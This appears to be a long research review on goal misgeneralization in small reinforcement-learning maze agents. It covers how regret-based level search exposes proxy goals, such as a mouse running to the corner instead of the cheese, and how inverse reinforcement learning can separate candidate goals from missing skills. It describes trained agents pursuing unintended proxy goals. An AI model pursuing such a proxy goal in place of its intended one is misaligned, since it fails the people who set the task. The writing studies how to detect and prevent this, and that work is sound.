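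Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot these increases but do not state them as factors, though the thresholds allow a guess. If a mouse needs about the same amount of practice with displaced cheese under either method, an adversary that succeeds at 1% where domain randomization needs 10% has raised the share of such practice roughly tenfold.

ACCEL with the exact estimate was the most robust combination, preventing the proxy goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%. ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new levels in a run of 200 million training steps, so at that share it probably drew around 16 distinguishing ones. When it copied a level with displaced cheese, it changed the walls but kept the cheese in the same place. In the corner game, the mouse could therefore have practised with the cheese in only about 16 places away from the corner, yet it did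 well on test levels with the cheese anywhere. It had apparently learned to look for the cheese, not just a list of places.

Robust replay with the sampled estimate was generally the least robust. Every method failed when the share of distinguishing levels in the mixture was low enough, because the adversary's share of them shrank too.

### Keys and chests, where the estimate misled the search

The exception was the keys game with the sampled estimate, where the adversaries did not reliably raise the share of distinguishing levels and ACCEL trained worse agents than domain randomization.

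The sampled estimate works in the cheese games because a single lucky arrival earns nearly the best possible return. In the keys game, a high return requires several successes in a row. On a distinguishing level there are only three chests, so a mouse is unlikely to open all of them by chance. Its best return on the level stays low, and the estimate mistakes a large shortfall for a small one. Invented numbers show how this can reverse the ranking of two levels:

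| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Average return | Exact regret | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.35 |

An adversary using the exact estimate would choose the distinguishing level, while one using the sampled estimate would choose the usual level, where the mouse does fairly well but has done better at least once.

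Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility hurt it here because it followed the biased estimate further than robust replay did. This is plausible, since ACCEL copies whatever scores highly. If the usual levels score highest, their copies will tend to fill the buffer and push out the rare distinguishing levels. Domain randomization at least keeps the share of distinguishing levels that the mixture provides.

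With the exact estimate, ACCEL succeeded in the same game with the same edits. The two estimates differ only in how they obtain the best return, so the comparison isolates the cause of the failure well. The failure is still the more realistic result, because a developer of a complex system would not have the solver. The researchers suggest estimating the best return with a separate policy trained for the purpose, as in PAIRED, or with the critic's predictions. Experiments in other mazes with PAIRED and with critic-based scores showed weaknesses in both methods.

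### Checking that the mice pursued the proxy goal

The researchers also checked whether the low returns on distinguishing levels came from the proxy goal or from a lack of skill. They tested every mouse on the usual levels and scored its behaviour on distinguishing levels under the proxy goal, which they never used in training.

In the cheese games, all the mice did well on the usual levels. Where mice trained with domain randomization earned a low return under the intended goal, they earned a high return under the proxy goal, so they could evidently cross an unfamiliar maze to reach the corner or the dish. This is good evidence that a general lack of skill did not cause the low returns, since a mouse that can reach the dish can presumably reach the cheese in the same maze.

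The evidence is weaker for keys and chests, where a proxy goal is hard to define exactly. The researchers instead measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected more than it can use. But keys are everywhere on such a level, and a mouse that had trouble planning a route to the chests might also pick up many of them. The measure therefore can't fully separate a mouse that pursues keys as a goal from one that plans poorly.

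Training on the opposite kind of level also caused problems in the keys game. Mice trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did worse on levels with three keys and ten chests, which they had never seen. Replacing one kind of level with the other only changed which levels the mice did badly on, so a mixture was safer than either kind alone.

### More training, and a search for low returns

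Robust replay and ACCEL use more simulation than domain randomization. Every method learned from the same number of steps, but the adversary needs further attempts to score new and edited levels. In the cheese games, a training run with these methods took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization. The advantage of the regret methods might therefore have come from the extra computing.

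To test this, the researchers trained mice in the dish game by domain randomization for 1,500 million steps instead of 200 million. At a share of 0.1%, the extra training gradually removed the problem. At lower shares it helped less and less, and even the longest runs did worse than most of the regret methods did after 200 million steps. Going by the reported replay rates, a regret method simulates about 600 million steps in all to learn from 200 million, so the long runs used about two and a half times as much simulation. This experiment covered only the dish game, where domain randomization had been most robust, and used three runs per setting.

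The researchers also tested whether any search for difficult levels would have worked, by running robust replay and two versions of ACCEL with a different score, which favoured the levels with the lowest return. These adversaries failed at every share of distinguishing levels. Their mice did badly even on the usual levels, where mice trained by domain randomization did well.

The adversaries had filled their buffers with levels on which the mouse earned nothing. In the corner game, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most shares of distinguishing levels, and around 50% were unsolvable when distinguishing levels were common. About 18% of the levels from the program that puts the cheese in the corner were unsolvable. Walls seal off a corner more easily than a place in the middle of the grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think training failed mainly because the mouse hardly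 ever received a reward to learn from. The regret methods, by contrast, quickly removed levels with unreachable cheese.

When the paper appeared in 2025, nobody had tested searches for variety or for learnability against proxy goals. A search for learnability might have trouble exposing them, because learnability is 0 on levels that the mouse never solves. The search would select levels with displaced cheese only if the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by accident.

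### Giving the dish more weight

In the dish game, the cheese and the dish are almost interchangeable to the mouse. Each is a single marked cell on a map, and in most training levels they are in the same cell. To produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, the researchers gave the network six identical maps of the dish and only one of the cheese, which makes the dish easier to learn from.

They then varied the number of dish maps from 1 to 24. With a single map, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Each increase made domain randomization more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish. The increases affected the regret methods much less, and their adversaries chose distinguishing levels about as often regardless of the number of maps. The researchers suspect that the extra maps change how the mouse responds to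 a level but do not prevent the adversary from detecting the level's high regret.

The result shows that the 1% threshold for domain randomization in this game depends on the choice of six maps. It is also an example of inductive bias, which the theorems leave out. The reward and the levels were the same in all these runs, but a detail of how the network received its input largely determined which goal plain training produced. A developer of a larger system would rarely know which features its network learns from easily. Regret search is attractive partly because it seems to depend less on which features those are.

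### Which edits ACCEL may make

In the main experiments, ACCEL's editing rule could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. The researchers compared it with three other rules, and all four apply 12 small edits to each copied level. The table describes the rules for the corner game, where α is the share of distinguishing levels in the mixture.

| Rule | Can edits move the cheese? | Effect on rare distinguishing levels |
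|---|---|---|
| Preserving | No | A copy of a distinguishing level is also distinguishing |
| Constant | The last edit always resets it, to a random cell with probability α and otherwise to the corner | Copies nearly always put the cheese back in the corner |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of resetting it in the same way | About 35% of copies leave the cheese where it was |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always moves it to a random cell | Nearly every copy is distinguishing |

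Among the rules that respected the rarity of distinguishing levels, the preserving rule did best, the constant rule worst, and the binomial rule came in between. Suppose α is 0.01%. Under the constant rule, a copy of a distinguishing level has about one chance in 10,000 of remaining distinguishing, so ACCEL can hardly multiply a rare find. Under the preserving rule, every copy remains distinguishing, and a single find can produce many similar levels. Keeping the relevant feature mattered more here than a tiny chance of creating it anew. (For keys and chests with the sampled estimate, the binomial rule did as badly as the preserving one.)

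The unrestricted rule filled the buffer with distinguishing levels at every share of such levels in the original mixture, including 0%, and with either estimate of regret. ACCEL could therefore prevent the proxy goal even when the original mixture contained no level that exposed it.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to automate the search for misleading factors, but it depended heavily on the researchers writing an edit that moves the cheese. The rule applied that edit to every copy, so the experiment comes close to training on random cheese positions, which the researchers expected it to match. A developer who knew enough to write such a rule could also randomize the cheese directly, and domain randomization would then work as well. A harder and more useful test, which the experiments did not include, would give ACCEL many possible edits without indicating which few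 matter.

### Cheese near the corner, and blind spots

The theorem doesn't cover situations outside the level space. The researchers tried a milder version of this problem in the corner game. During training, they restricted the displaced cheese to a square region at the corner, whose size varied from a few cells to the whole grid. They then tested the mouse with the cheese anywhere.

Domain randomization did badly for every region size at the shares the researchers tried, from 0.03% to 1%. Robust replay and ACCEL increased the share of levels with slightly displaced cheese, and in some cases the resulting mice went to the cheese wherever it was. A mouse can therefore sometimes learn the intended goal from levels that contradict the proxy goal only slightly. It is unclear how often this happens, because the researchers did only one training run at three of the four shares and three runs at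 the fourth.

A high average return can also hide particular failures. For each combination of method and share in the corner game, the researchers tested one trained mouse on a single layout with fixed walls and a fixed start. They moved the cheese to each of 122 cells and recorded the average return at each position. Mice trained with more advanced methods or larger shares generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still did badly at certain positions.

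If a mouse failed at 5 of the 122 positions, its average return would fall by only about 4%, which would be easy to miss in an average over random levels. But its regret at those positions would be close to 1, so an ideal adversary would find them and train the mouse on them. The blind spots are therefore direct evidence that the real adversaries did not reach minimax regret. However, they come from one mouse per setting in one layout, and other mice might have blind spots elsewhere, or none.

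The map of positions is a systematic probe, much more thorough than moving the cheese once. It works because the researchers knew to vary the cheese's position.

### What the researchers knew beforehand

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied proxy goals that were already known. In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed a navigation task with a misleading location as a way to produce goal misgeneralization, and Matthew Barnett proposed the change from scarce to plentiful keys. Langosco and colleagues had built earlier versions of all three games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then wrote the programs that generate distinguishing levels, set how often those levels appeared, and based the edit rules on whether an edit could switch a level between distinguishing and non-distinguishing. Their measurements also relied on knowing the proxy goals. For example, they counted distinguishing levels in the corner game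 by checking whether the cheese was outside the corner.

The adversaries had none of this information, only returns and estimates of regret, but they still picked out the distinguishing levels in most cases. The experiments are therefore a fair test of one part of the developer's work, finding rare troublesome levels in a level space that contains them and training on them often enough. They do not test whether the level space of a new task would contain the right levels, or whether a developer who did not know the proxy goal could recognize it from the levels the adversary chose.

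The games are also very small. The mouse sees the whole maze, the reward is correct on every level, and half the regret runs use the exact best possible return. Each of these conditions favours regret search, and the keys game shows what can happen when one is missing.

### Later work

A limited search up to October 2026 found no replication of these experiments. The closest later study it found is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which examines agents trained with over 100 pipelines, each tested on more than 250 environments unlike those in training. It aims to predict from the training pipeline how an agent will behave in new environments, focusing on agents trained in several stages, each with its own goal. The theorem about average return does not answer this question. The dish maps suggest that the answer may depend on small details of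 the pipeline.

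## Wrong goal or missing skill: what a high-regret level shows

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could check for proxy goals in their maze games because they had built those goals in. A developer who runs the same search on an unfamiliar agent gets only a set of scored levels, and even an exact regret value does not show why the agent failed.

### Two mice in the same maze

Suppose a maze has its cheese far from the corner. Reaching the cheese earns 1 and there is no discounting, so the best possible return is 1. The corner mouse always runs to the corner and never gets the cheese. The clumsy mouse tries for the cheese but gets lost half the time. The figures in the table are calculated from the definitions of the scores, not measured in an experiment, assuming that each mouse's critic correctly predicts its success rate in this maze and that PAIRED's agents make five attempts each.

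| Score | Corner mouse | Clumsy mouse |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0.5 |
| PAIRED's estimate, if the antagonist reaches the cheese | 1 | 0.5 |
| PAIRED's estimate, if the antagonist behaves like the mouse | 0 | About 0.47 |
| MaxMC, if the corner mouse has never reached the cheese | 0 | 0.5 |
| MaxMC, if the corner mouse has reached it once by luck | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25 |

The corner mouse's failure has the higher true regret. Yet its learnability score is zero, the same as for a maze with walled-off cheese, and so is its MaxMC score until the mouse has reached the cheese once. PAIRED also fails to detect the failure if the antagonist shares the corner habit. Shared clumsiness distorts PAIRED's regret estimate much less, because the antagonist will almost certainly reach the cheese in one of its five attempts.

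The assumption about the critic favours MaxMC. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to value the end of the level. If the corner mouse's critic similarly valued the corner, predicting 0.9 at every step, MaxMC would be −0.9 before the lucky success and only 0.1 after it. The sampled estimate in the maze games avoids this problem because it subtracts the mouse's actual returns.

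A mouse that heads for the cheese but gets lost every time has a true regret of 1 and a learnability of 0, the same as the corner mouse. Likewise, a mouse that goes to the corner on half its attempts and to the cheese on the other half has the same true regret and learnability as the clumsy mouse. A better estimate of regret would not distinguish the mice in either pair, because their true regret is the same.

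### What selecting by learnability might miss

Sampling for Learnability, the method of Rutherford and colleagues, takes half its training levels from the 1,000 most learnable of 25,000 random mazes and the other half at random. If 1% of random mazes have the cheese away from the corner, the 25,000 include about 250 such mazes.

Suppose the agent solves those 250 levels about half the time and they all enter the buffer. They then make up a quarter of the buffer and about 13% of all training levels. If the agent instead always runs to the corner, none of them enter the buffer. The agent then sees displaced cheese only in the random half of its training, so these levels make up 0.5% of training, half the share that domain randomization would provide. In that case, the selection would make the proxy goal harder to correct.

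Two things could prevent this. If the mouse reaches displaced cheese by accident 10% of the time, the maze has a learnability of 0.09, which may be enough for it to enter the buffer once the mouse has mastered most other mazes. The method might also select mazes with displaced cheese early in training, before the mouse has formed the habit of running to the corner, because an inexperienced mouse wanders and sometimes finds the cheese wherever it is.

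Only an experiment could show how much these effects matter, and a direct search in October 2026 found none. The question matters in practice because newer methods also use the score, including Mitsides and colleagues' DiCode. DiCode only uses a level as a parent if the agent solves it at least half the time, so a level where the agent reliably pursues the wrong goal would never become a parent.

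Learnability is easier to defend as a way to choose training levels. Rutherford and colleagues cite a proof that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each training step. But a level that doesn't help the agent improve at the next step may still be the one a developer most needs to see.

### What the published searches measured

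The papers on PAIRED, replay and ACCEL mostly report how often trained agents solve hard test levels, usually ones that people designed by hand. An agent that reaches the end of a labyrinth must have both the skill and something close to the right goal, but a failure doesn't show which was missing. PAIRED's agents failed 82% of their trials on the layout called Maze, and the figure would be the same whether they got lost or walked confidently to the wrong place. Getting lost is far more likely, since their training mazes had put the goal in many different places.

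Rutherford and colleagues improved the choice of test levels by testing each agent on the levels where it did worst, but they too report a success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues learned more about the football agent TiZero by watching it play, and most of the weaknesses they named look like missing skills. Among the regret experiments, only those by Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured both skill and the pursuit of a proxy goal.

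### From a found level to a diagnosis

A developer who wants to know why an agent failed on a level needs the same two pieces of evidence.

1. **Skill shown elsewhere.** The agent should succeed on levels that call for the same abilities. The agent with the flipped view in the coloured-spheres experiment would fail this check.
2. **A high return under a named candidate goal.** On the failed level, the agent should do well by some other standard. The corner mouse earns 1 under a reward for reaching the corner, while the mouse that always gets lost earns little or nothing.

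Only the second check requires a hypothesis about the agent's goal, and the search does not supply one, because it returns only the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. A person who watches the mouse sit in a corner will guess a goal at once, but a single run to the top left corner fits "go to the corner", "go to the top wall", "go as far as possible from the start" and "go where the cheese usually is". Several levels together would rule out some of these goals, but a search for high regret does not select for levels that do so.

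A wrong belief is a third possible cause of high regret. A mouse that sees only a few cells may want the cheese and still try the corner first, because the cheese has nearly always been there. If the attempt ends soon afterwards, its return is 0, the same as for a mouse whose goal is the corner. To distinguish the two, the developer would have to watch what the mouse does when it finds the corner empty, since a mouse that wants the cheese should start looking elsewhere.

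*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour, because the behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. In the general population, treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of patients and treatment 0 in 40%. The developers then consider using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level.

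Two internal models of the disease fit everything the system has seen:

| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The first model is true. A system with the second would choose the worse treatment for the new patients while pursuing exactly the intended goal, and its earlier decisions would not have revealed this. Bellot and colleagues also prove when past behaviour does rule out a decision in a new situation. Roughly, this is easier when the new condition was common in training. Distinguishing levels matter most when they were rare in training, so ruling out a decision tends to be harder for them.

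### Choosing levels that separate candidate goals

A developer could instead choose levels on which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. This idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour.

One environment is rarely enough to identify an agent's goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a grid where an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little less and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations fit the first layout. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's behavior in one new layout shows that it values y, and its behavior in another shows that it prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

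**The test for a candidate.** Let R be a candidate reward, written as a list with one number for each state. The agent's policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a) · (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, P_a holds the same probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R is the agent's expected return from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality means that the agent would never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Each new environment adds inequalities, and only the rewards that satisfy all of them remain candidates.

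Some ambiguity always remains. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the best behaviour, so Amin and Singh treat rewards that differ only in these ways as the same. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent values all states equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a few experiments are enough to find out how much the agent values each state. Each of the first experiments pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and switching to the other, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds shows how much the agent values that state on a scale from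 0 to 1. For a grid of 169 tiles, about 8 experiments would find the best tile, 8 the worst, and 7 more would measure every other value to within 0.01. But the experimenter must see what the agent would do on every tile and be able to send it across the grid in one step, which no arrangement of walls can do.

Amin and Singh also give a method for an experimenter with a limited set of environments, such as mazes in which only the walls can change. For each available maze, the method finds the behaviour, among those that fit a remaining candidate goal, that would eliminate the fewest candidates. It then runs the maze where this worst case eliminates the most. They prove that the method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to learn almost as much.

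The tests used 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The experimenter saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. Error is the largest mistake about the value of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the mazes were chosen | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Random, the better of two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
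| Chosen to eliminate candidates | 16 | 0.97 |
| Chosen to eliminate candidates | 25 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement came simply from using several mazes. Choosing them well reduced the remaining error by almost three quarters, although the practical version compared only ten random mazes in each round.

These mazes do not necessarily have high regret. If the cheese is in the corner at the end of a long winding route, a mouse that gets lost has high regret, but the maze does not show whether its goal is the cheese or the corner, because both goals require the same path. If the corner is a few steps off the route to the cheese, a mouse that visits it on the way has almost no regret, but the detour shows that the corner attracts it.

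### Regret over candidate goals

Regret can still guide the choice if it covers uncertainty about the goal. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to learn what a human expert values from a few demonstrations. They choose the next environment T by

max over T of min over π of the average, over plausible rewards R, of [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

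V*(R, T) is the best possible return in environment T if R is the true reward, and V(π, R, T) is the return policy π gets there. The method looks for the environment where the best compromise policy for the plausible rewards loses the most return. A maze scores zero if the same behaviour is optimal under all the plausible rewards, however hard the maze is, and an impossible maze also scores zero. If no available environment scores above zero, optimizing the average of the plausible rewards already gives optimal behaviour in all available environments, so the remaining uncertainty about the reward makes no difference there.

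In a small maze with three goal squares and patches of lava, the method located all three goals and the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. A single fixed maze did not reveal all three goals, because the expert always walked to the nearest one. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three, and some gave no information because they were unsolvable.

The results were more mixed on four harder control tasks. The table gives the returns of new policies trained on the inferred rewards and tested in unfamiliar versions of each task. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

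| Environments the expert acted in | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the default one | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Several, chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Several, chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |

Choosing environments by regret helped in two of the four tasks, and those gains were only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds. Careful choice matters so much here because human demonstrations are expensive to collect. But a developer can easily watch a simulated mouse thousands of times, so random mazes may be good enough unless the informative ones are very rare.

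Other work has varied the setting. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2021 method by He and Dragan in which a person writes a reward and a program looks for an unusual environment where it fails, so that the person can correct it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant, provided its objective also rewards some randomness in its choices. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies an observer who sees only part of an agent's behaviour and changes the agent's incentives to learn its type, for example whether it is an employee or an intruder.

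### What an agent has to be like

These methods make strong assumptions about the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result: the agent must see everything relevant, maximize its reward perfectly and generalize perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments.

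Assuming that an agent maximizes its reward perfectly makes it impossible to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill. Under that assumption, a mouse that gets lost and ends up in a dead end must prefer the dead end. For their small maze, Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that the expert usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with a parameter for how reliable it is. This accounts for random mistakes, but a mouse that always turns the wrong way at a certain kind of junction would still appear to want something there.

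The agent must also pursue the same goal in every environment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies this in agents that learned to reach one object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, where the colour and shape it had trained on could appear on different objects. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

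They then gave every object a score for each agent, with higher scores for objects the agent should favour. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the rest about 90% of the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

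Recording "neither" separately prevents an agent that gets lost from being counted as preferring the other object, but an agent that wants neither object would also be recorded as "neither". The test covers only the colours and shapes that the researchers included, so an agent that always went to the nearer object would appear to have no preference.

Amin and Singh's method needs less guesswork on a fixed grid, where it can assign a value to every square and so reveal an unsuspected attraction to the corner. But values for squares cannot express "go to the cheese" if the cheese moves from maze to maze. The experimenter would have to add the cheese's position to the description of each state, along with the positions of dishes, keys or anything else that might attract the agent.
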